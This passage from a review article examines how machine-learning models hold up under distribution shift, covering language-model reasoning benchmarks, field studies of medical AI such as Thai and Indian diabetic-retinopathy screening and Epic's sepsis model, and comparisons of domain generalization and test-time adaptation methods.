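Small models trained on letter strings may reveal little about large ones trained on much of the web. Zhao, Tan and colleagues reply that only a controlled environment can separate reasoning from memory, and that the failures persisted across the model sizes and output settings they tried. Their results show that a larger model does not necessarily do better with the same narrow data, but not what happens with broader data. Broader data might help, because a model can fit examples of two operations without learning a general rule for combining operations. In the CLIP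 experiments in the previous section, models needed many styles in training before they could handle a new one.

### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests large models on problems designed to be new to them. Its small interactive games, all of which people can solve, come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

Scores on such games also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, manages the record of earlier moves and sends the model's actions back to the game. If the harness drops part of a long record, a model can fail a game whose rules it had already worked out. A fair comparison therefore needs the same harness for every model.

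If large models could only repeat reasoning patterns tied to particular training tasks, they should do badly on games with unknown rules. A high score would therefore make it hard to extend the DataAlchemy result to all language models. But it would not refute the more cautious claim that performance depends on how close a problem is to the training data. Even if the test games stay secret, the type of game is known, so developers could train models on thousands of similar games. A high score could then reflect a general skill at discovering rules, practice with this type of game, or both.

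### What counts as unfamiliar

When developers do not disclose their training data, outsiders can make a problem new in some respects but not all. Hu and colleagues used three sets of school mathematics problems that differ in how new they are. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may have trained on its questions. GSM-Symbolic keeps the structure of those problems but changes the names and numbers. GSM1k consists of newly written problems in the same style. The five models averaged 71.8% on GSM8K, 67.9% on GSM-Symbolic and 65.1% on GSM1k.

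The models may have scored lower on GSM1k because they had memorized some GSM8K answers, or because the new problems are slightly harder. In both cases, school arithmetic is still familiar to them. Spoken phrasing lowered scores by an average of 7.1 points on GSM1k and 9.0 on GSM8K, so memorized questions were not the main cause of that drop.

If a problem is written after a model's training has ended, its exact text cannot have been in the training data, but the method for solving it may have been. With DataAlchemy, researchers can guarantee that a combination of operations is new, but only for small models in a very simple environment. ARC-AGI-3 tests the strongest models, but outsiders cannot check how closely its games resemble the models' training data. A claim that a model handles unfamiliar problems therefore needs to specify whether the wording, the numbers, the problem or the method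 of solving it was new.

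## Studies of deployed systems

Field studies measure how a model performs under the mix of changes that occurs in deployment, which no experimenter chose. A clinic's photographs, for example, may be darker than the training images, come from a different camera and show older patients. These studies also cover the people and procedures around the model, such as who takes the picture, how long the result takes and whether anyone acts on it. But field researchers can rarely isolate the cause of a failure. When a model does worse at one hospital than at another, the cause could be the patients, equipment, records or treatment, since all of these usually differ.

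### Eye screening in Thailand

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a Google Health network to detect diabetic retinopathy. This disease of the retina can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early, and Thailand had only 200 retina specialists for about 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. The network detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

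*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the network had learned from high-quality scans and that Google had designed the system to reject images below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected images that they believed showed no disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system processed the images on remote servers. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

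An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the problems the system had in the clinics. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier test of the same system, used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, but it included only gradable images and so left out the kind that caused the most trouble in the clinics. Rejecting a poor image is reasonable, since a guess could miss a disease that causes blindness, but the rejections burdened patients because the clinics had no quick alternative.

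The system remained accurate in a later study. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where regional retina specialists also checked every image for safety. The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, while the specialists detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

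These results are compatible with the earlier complaints, because a system can be accurate on the images it accepts and still reject too many. The sites referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, but that figure includes referrals for disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many people travelled only because of an unreadable image. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes could not be photographed.

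### Later eye-screening deployments

Google Health now works with partners in India and Thailand to offer the screening free to millions of people. After the system had screened about 600,000 patients in India, Brant, Singh and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). For the two most severe stages of the disease, sensitivity (the share of cases detected) was 97.0%, and specificity (the share of other patients correctly cleared) was 96.4%. The system rated four severe cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral.

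This is good evidence that a deployed system can stay accurate for years, though the test was easier than it appears. The training data included images from Indian hospitals, so patients like these were not entirely new to the system. The sample also left out photographs on which the three graders could not reach a consensus, and these were probably among the hardest.

The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs as unreadable, while the graders rejected 13.1%, so it rejected at least 351 that people could read. Among patients over 60 it rejected 32.5%, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that do not open fully. The sensitivity of 97.0% matches 129 of 133 severe cases, but the graders found 146, which suggests that the system rejected the other 13 photographs. Those patients were not missed, because a rejected image also led to a referral.

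Developers partly choose how many images their systems reject. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), the product IDx-DR could not analyse the images of 25.5% of the 1,716 patients examined. Another product, RetCAD, flagged images from about 7% of the same patients for exclusion but still gave a score for them.

A system that accepts nearly every image can report disease too often. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial systems on 250 people with diabetes in northern India. A specialist found diabetic retinopathy in about 27% of the readable eyes, while one system reported it in 89% of all eyes. The system the researchers chose for further use had a specificity of 96% but a sensitivity of only 68%.

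Duggal and colleagues used that system, after its developer had revised it, on 343 patients at a community health centre. Human graders could not read 50 of the eyes, 21 of which had cataracts, but the system rejected only 4 of those 50. The paper almost certainly swaps the system's sensitivity and specificity, which it gives as 99.6% and 64.7%. The system found disease in 124 eyes and the graders in 189, so it cannot have detected more than about 66% of the cases. It also detected only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

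Agreement between the system and the graders on image quality rose from no better than chance in February to substantial in June. Duggal and colleagues attribute this to the optometrist taking better pictures with practice. But of the 64 patients referred, they confirmed that only nine sought further care, and five of those went to places without eye services. The most common reason for not seeking care was the harvest.

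The way people use a system can also affect its accuracy. In an experiment described in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. When volunteers used them for help with a medical problem, the results were worse than with a Google search, because of how the volunteers asked their questions.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

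Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Several external validations, including a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and others, found that Epic's model was poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without it and was badly calibrated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in such studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

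Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the order comes too late to be much use. Another is that its developers had compared its predictions with labels that did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis.

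Epic released a second version in 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, the first version was a regression model with the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second combines many decision trees and learns from local patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The first had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second did better at every site:

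| Health system | AUROC, second version | Alert threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

Wong and colleagues set each threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. They excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. The last column, calculated from the published figures, counts those patients as missed.

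A hospital can't simply copy another's settings, because Michigan would have flagged fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37. False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours.

Each site had adjusted the second version to its own past patients, so unfamiliar patients are unlikely to explain most of the variation between sites. Wong and colleagues instead suggest that sepsis was harder to predict at some sites than at others. The two sites with the lowest scores were specialist centres, which had more complex patients and more cases of sepsis that began after admission, which are harder to predict.

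It is also unclear what made the second version better, because Epic changed the algorithm, changed the definition of sepsis and added local training at the same time. Alerts may also have inflated its score, because the study's definition of sepsis requires antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues consider a large inflation unlikely because recorded sepsis rates did not change. They did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

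By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version. More than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### Networks that recognize the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) simulated screening with archived chest X-rays instead of studying a deployed system, which gave them control that field studies lack. Their 158,323 images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed signs of pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health and a network in Indiana, where about 1% did.

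A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources combined, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Most of the high score came from recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as networks trained on each hospital alone.

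Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. But when Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, most regions of the NIH images were enough on their own to identify the source. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish emergency patients from those on the wards, because the two departments used different manufacturers' scanners. Training a model for a single hospital would therefore not necessarily remove the problem.

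To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the misleading score, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals combined | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
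| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but this advantage did not carry over to Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise and it is less certain that performance got worse.

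On the Indiana data, the network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 when trained with NIH data alone and 0.756 with Mount Sinai data alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiment gives no reason to avoid training on data from several hospitals. The combined test score was misleading, and scoring each hospital separately would have exposed the problem.

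### From cases to rates

Literature reviews show that researchers have rarely tested medical models outside the institutions that supplied the training data. *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 articles on deep learning from 2015 to 2019, of which 98% used existing records and only 77 (14%) tested their models on external data. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* (2025) covers 15 studies of skin cancer, of which one had an external test set, with 200 patients or images, and one collected its data prospectively.

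External tests have had varied results. Performance was significantly lower in three of Zech and colleagues' five comparisons, and the other two used the Indiana dataset, which is small enough that a loss could easily go undetected. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR had lower specificity than in an earlier trial (68.5% versus 90.7%) but higher sensitivity (95.9% versus 87.2%). The software reported disease more readily, which is a different problem from being less able to recognize it.

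Scores can also rise on external data. A network for children's chest X-rays, described in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, had an AUROC 5% to 11% higher on external images, probably because those images were easier, as human readers agreed on more of them. Epic's own tests of its second sepsis model gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, while some of the four external sites scored above that range and others below it. A hospital therefore can't predict its own score by subtracting a standard amount from the published one.

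### Do benchmark scores transfer?

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a Perspective article in PLOS Biology, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that a benchmark score predicts errors in use only if the test data vary in the same way as the deployment data. In an open-ended task, such as finding one species in camera-trap photographs, distance, angle, background and other animals can combine in too many ways for any test set to cover. They conclude that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses.

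A network trained on more than 3 million camera images from 18 US studies was about 97% accurate on data similar to its training data, but its accuracy fell as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. That was the worst result and not a typical one, but it shows that even large and varied training data may not be enough to keep a model accurate on new datasets.

The other examples provide less support for the article's claim. In a study of bird flocks, the models with the best computer-vision scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked them by hand. The scores may have measured the wrong thing, which can happen without distribution shift. Another example uses images deliberately altered to cause errors, so it provides little evidence about ordinary use. The last concerns medical imaging methods whose better results on unfamiliar data did not help them detect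 their own mistakes on familiar data, which is nearly the reverse of the article's claim.

The article relies on selected cases, so it can't establish how common such failures are. It also gives little weight to the difference between predicting a model's score and choosing between models. ImageNet's original test set, for example, overstated accuracy on new photographs but still ranked classifiers well. The Thai and Indian results on readable images are also evidence against dismissing nearly all such measures, at least for a well-defined medical task.

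O'Shea-Wheller and Murray propose that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a score to hold. They also propose that journals require more links to preview tools, which let users run a hosted model on their own labelled images.

Both are sensible, but a small local test can miss rare errors. In the Indian sample, 3.7% of readable photographs showed severe disease, so a clinic testing 100 of them would expect about four severe cases and would need about 2,700 photographs to get 100. The test images would also have to come from routine work, because carefully taken photographs would not have revealed the lighting problem in Thailand. No preview tool would have revealed the long trips to another clinic.

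### Which results get published

Published studies may make deployed systems look better than they are, because developers can often decide whether a test takes place or becomes public. Duggal and colleagues invited five companies. One declined, and another, whose product had US regulatory approval, left after interim results showed low specificity, so the published comparison covers only three. Google employees also helped write the Thai and Indian studies of Google's system. An independent team might have made different choices, such as keeping the images on which graders disagreed, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

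The published evidence may also be biased toward failures. A widely used product that fails makes a more interesting paper than one that works as expected, and a hospital may be more likely to investigate a model that its staff already distrust. Articles that warn of a crisis also tend to collect examples of failure. Validations of Epic's first model found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so a reader who saw only one of them could have thought the model useless or fairly good.

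It is hard to tell which bias is larger, because unpublished evaluations are hard to find. Brant and colleagues recommend that companies monitor all their medical algorithms after release and publish the results. This would help most if companies committed to publishing before they knew the results, and reported rejected images along with accuracy.

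## Trials of methods that try to restore performance

When a model loses accuracy at a new hospital or with a new camera, a developer can sometimes recover some of that accuracy by changing the training procedure or adjusting the trained model. The method depends on the available data, which may be labelled examples from several other settings, unlabelled examples from the new setting, or a few labelled examples from the new setting.

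### Training on several domains

A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital or a style of picture. With labelled data from several domains, a developer can look for patterns that hold in all of them. Let $R_d$ be the average loss in domain $d$, $\phi$ the part of a network that computes features, and $w$ the last layer, which turns features into answers. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed in 2019, solves

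$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_d R_d(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_d(w' \circ \phi) \ \text{for every } d$$

The condition requires the same last layer to be the best possible in every domain. If a metal marker on an X-ray predicts pneumonia strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, the best weight for the marker differs between the hospitals, so the features have to leave it out.

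Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_h \max_G R_G(h)$$

Here $h$ is the whole model and $G$ is a group, which can be a domain or a category of people. Ordinary training may neglect a small group because it hardly affects the average.

Researchers had tested such methods with different networks and tuning, which made their scores hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed. They compared ordinary training (ERM) with eight other methods on seven image datasets, hiding one domain at a time for testing. Each method got 20 random choices of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, and the whole study took 45,900 trained networks. Average accuracy depended on how they selected the final model:

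| Data used to select the model | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by as much as one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't rule out that some method could, and they suspect that ordinary training did better than in earlier papers because they used a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning.

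Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, shows why model selection matters. It consists of coloured handwritten digits in two classes. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of images, while its colour agrees in 90%, 80% or 10%, depending on the domain. Suppose the 10% domain is used for testing. On held-out images from the other two domains, a classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time and one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time, so a developer who selects by accuracy on these images picks the colour classifier. It then scores 10% in the test domain, where the shape classifier would have scored 75%. This selection rule would discard the shape classifier even if IRM found it.

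On Colored MNIST, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy with the first selection rule and 70.2% when selection used labels from the test domain. ERM averaged 58.5% with the same labels. IRM's lead in the last row of the table comes entirely from this dataset, since IRM was an average of 1.8 points behind ERM on the other six.

*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends model selection on the test domain as more realistic, since few people would deploy a model without checking it on some local data. That is reasonable, but a developer with labelled local data can also train on it, so the fair comparison is with fine-tuning rather than with ordinary training that never used those labels.

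### What later evaluations changed

Most networks in these tests start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may already cover the "new" domain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning a whole network with linear probing, which trains only the last layer on top of the pretrained features. On OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing scored 67.9% and full fine-tuning 65.5% after pretraining with labels. After pretraining without labels, the scores were 43.4% and 57.3%. Much of the accuracy after labelled pretraining therefore came from ImageNet's labels rather than from what the network learned by comparing domains.

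Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels and testing each model on several new domains. The rankings of methods changed when they applied these rules. But useful pretraining still helps someone deploying a model, regardless of how it affects comparisons between training methods.

Pretraining also limits newer methods built on CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on other domains, accuracy was close to perfect on well-matched images and could be near zero on poorly matched ones. All the methods they tested did badly on the poorly matched images, and recent methods did no better than older ones.

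Better pretrained networks also leave less room for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gives the classifier information about each image's domain. On PACS, this raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 network, but with a large CLIP network, accuracy was 98.59% with or without this information.

Some apparent gains come from comparing results produced in different set-ups. IB-ERM has a published accuracy of 56.4% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, while a standard benchmark reports 46.1% for ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods and reported 50.3% for IB-ERM and 49.0% for ERM, which reduced the gap from about ten points to about one.

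*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a method that learns a separate scale for the features of each training domain. In 384 runs, it scored 0.8 to 3.0 points below standard empirical risk minimization (ERM) on all four datasets. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only four datasets, even a consistent result can't give a p-value below 0.125.

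*What's in a Latent?* (2025) reports that a method using features from an image generator averaged 66.3% on five DomainBed datasets. In 2020, ERM averaged 63.8% on DomainBed's five datasets other than the digits. Part of the 2.5-point gain could come from the set-up, given how much ERM's own score on TerraIncognita varied.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Group DRO tries to improve accuracy for the worst-served group, but DomainBed measures average accuracy. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports both. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, ordinary training gave 88.6% accuracy overall but only 41.7% in the worst group. Group DRO, using patients' race as the known attribute, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.6% but lowered overall accuracy to 80.9%.

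The improvement may not have come from knowing the groups. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes and no group labels gave 74.6% in the worst group and 79.3% overall. Gourabathina and colleagues' new method, which also needs no group labels, did about as well.

Group DRO protects only the groups a developer has listed. Suppose one model has error rates of 10%, 20% and 10% in three groups, and another has 15%, 15% and 30%. If the developer lists only the first two groups, Group DRO selects the second model because its highest error in those groups is 15% rather than 20%, even though the third group's error is three times as high. Methods that infer the groups can also reduce accuracy. One of them, Just Train Twice, retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. On records of heart patients, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to 67.2%.

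Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that small groups also make tuning unreliable. If a group has only five validation examples, for instance, one changed answer moves its measured accuracy by 20 points. The method they found most consistently effective, which Bender helped develop, edits images until the model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has really changed. The method needs no group labels, but the teacher must be an expert or an unbiased model.

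### Test-time adaptation

Without any labels from the new setting, a developer can still adjust a model on the inputs it receives. Most methods start from the normalization layers found in many networks, which rescale each feature $z$:

$$\hat{z} = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. If fog halves a feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, a typical value becomes 5, which the layer treats as unusually low. Tent, a widely used method from 2021, works as follows:

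1. Collect a batch of new inputs and replace $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the values for that batch.
2. Compute the model's class probabilities $p_k$ for each input, and their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the model is unsure.
3. Change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the average entropy.
4. Continue from the changed model with the next batch.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, who introduced Tent, reported that the first step alone lowered a ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C from 59.5% to 49.9%, and that the full method lowered it to 44.0%. (The test-time training for MRI described earlier uses the recorded measurements instead of entropy.)

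The first step relies on a large and varied batch. If each image contributes one independent value, the error in the estimated mean is about an eighth of a standard deviation with 64 images and half a standard deviation with four. If class proportions change, subtracting the mean can also remove information that distinguishes the classes. Suppose a feature averages 12 for cats and 8 for dogs. In a balanced batch the mean is 10, so cats are above it and dogs below. In a batch of only cats the mean is 12, and subtracting it removes the difference that identified them.

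Later methods perform better on small batches. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports 59.55% accuracy for its method when images arrive one at a time, more than 10 points above Tent.

Lowering entropy makes the model more confident in its answers, whether they are right or wrong, so each mistake can reinforce the next. Entropy is lowest when the model gives every input the same answer with full confidence. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studied methods in which one copy of the model, the teacher, guides another and usually changes along with it. On long sequences of images, accuracy fell by at least 1% in 21 of 40 cases. Keeping the teacher fixed raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 to 12.2 points with batches of 64, depending on the method, and by 7.4 to 25.2 points with smaller batches. Collapse still occurred three times with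 small batches.

Other remedies include resetting the model, which *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies, and asking a person to label some of the data. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) points out that most methods that use human labels request them for every batch, so the number of labels needed grows for as long as the system runs.

It is hard to predict how any of these methods would perform over years of use. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that most evaluations use artificially corrupted data and at most tens of successive shifts, while a deployed system could face hundreds or thousands.

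### When adaptation makes a model worse

Another method uses unlabelled inputs to retrain a network so that its features have the same distribution in the old and new data. This can backfire when the class proportions differ. Suppose half the old images show cats but only 10% of the new ones do. If the features match perfectly, a classifier that is accurate on the old data will label half of the new images "cat", so at least 40% of its labels for the new images must be wrong.

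*Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (Orouji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term negative transfer for cases where adaptation does more harm than good. The paper explains that adaptation can succeed only if the two domains are "adaptable". This condition corresponds to a small $\lambda$ in the theory section, and confirming it requires labels from the new setting. Even a small labelled sample is valuable because it can reveal whether the adapted model is worse than the original.

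### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that continuing to train a pretrained model on a few labelled inputs can distort its features. The new last layer starts with random weights, so its early errors cause large changes in the layers below. Those changes mostly affect features that the fine-tuning examples activate, while features for other kinds of input stay roughly as they were. The last layer then adjusts to the changed features and works poorly with the unchanged ones.

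Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than training only the last layer (linear probing) on familiar data, but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Training the last layer first and then the whole network avoided most of the distortion that full fine-tuning causes in pretrained features, and was more accurate than either method on both kinds of data.

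Linear probing is a poor choice when the pretrained features don't suit the new images. In Yu and colleagues' tests on PACS, it scored 45.9% on sketches, while full fine-tuning scored 77.1%.

A second remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning usually works because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the weights in between also give good models. The averaged model needs no extra computation when it runs. Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. Averaging preserves robustness that the original model already had,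 so it can't help with inputs that neither model handles.

### Learning new kinds of damage without forgetting old ones

Fine-tuning causes much larger performance losses when an image-restoration network learns one kind of damage after another. In *Restoring Without Forgetting*, Ashrafee and Krawczyk (2026) fine-tuned a Restormer network pretrained for denoising on blur, rain, haze and low light in turn, without keeping earlier data. Afterwards, the network's average PSNR over all five kinds of damage was 13.62 dB.

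One method freezes the original network and trains a small adapter (a set of added layers) for each new kind of damage. Each adapter has about 3.6% as many parameters as the network. Old skills can't deteriorate because the weights they use never change. The method averaged 28.87 dB, compared with 26.72 dB for one network trained on all five kinds of damage at once.

In that comparison, the method is given the correct adapter. In practice, it has to choose one by comparing the mean and spread of an image's early features with typical values for each kind of damage. On artificially damaged test images, it chose correctly 79.7% of the time, and mistakes lowered the score by about 2 dB. These mistakes would remove nearly all of its lead over joint training, which doesn't need to choose an adapter.

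The choice of adapter was correct for 89.5% of 3,465 images from eleven existing test sets. More than half of the images came from two sets of blurred photographs, and the average over the eleven sets is about 85%. The choice was correct for only 7 of the 15 low-light images, where PSNR was 12.1 dB; the right adapter would have given 16.7 dB. Three of the test sets use artificial noise, although Ashrafee and Krawczyk describe the damage as real.

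Choosing the correct adapter does not always restore good performance. On one heavy-rain dataset, the method always picked the rain adapter but reached only 16.9 dB, because the rain was more severe than in training.

### Gains, data and risks

The gains below come from different tasks and baselines, so they don't rank the methods:

| Method | Data needed | Reported result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
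| Invariant learning | Labelled data from several domains | IRM 1.0 point below ordinary training (2020); a newer multi-domain method 0.8–3.0 points below (2026) | Model selection favours a shortcut |
| Group DRO | Labelled data with known groups | Worst group on chest X-rays: 42% to 70% (2026) | Lower average accuracy; unlisted groups may lose |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled new inputs | Error on ImageNet-C: 59.5% to 44.0% (2021); accuracy fell in 21 of 40 long runs (2026) | Small batches, changed class proportions, collapse |
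| Matching feature distributions | Labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs | Varies; sometimes worse than no adaptation | Negative transfer |
| Fine-tuning with weight averaging | Labelled examples of the new task | 4–6 points on shifted ImageNet data (2022) | Little help where the old model was already weak |
| Separate adapters for restoration | Damaged and clean pairs for each kind of damage | 28.9 dB, against 13.6 dB for repeated fine-tuning (2026) | Wrong adapter; damage more severe than in training |
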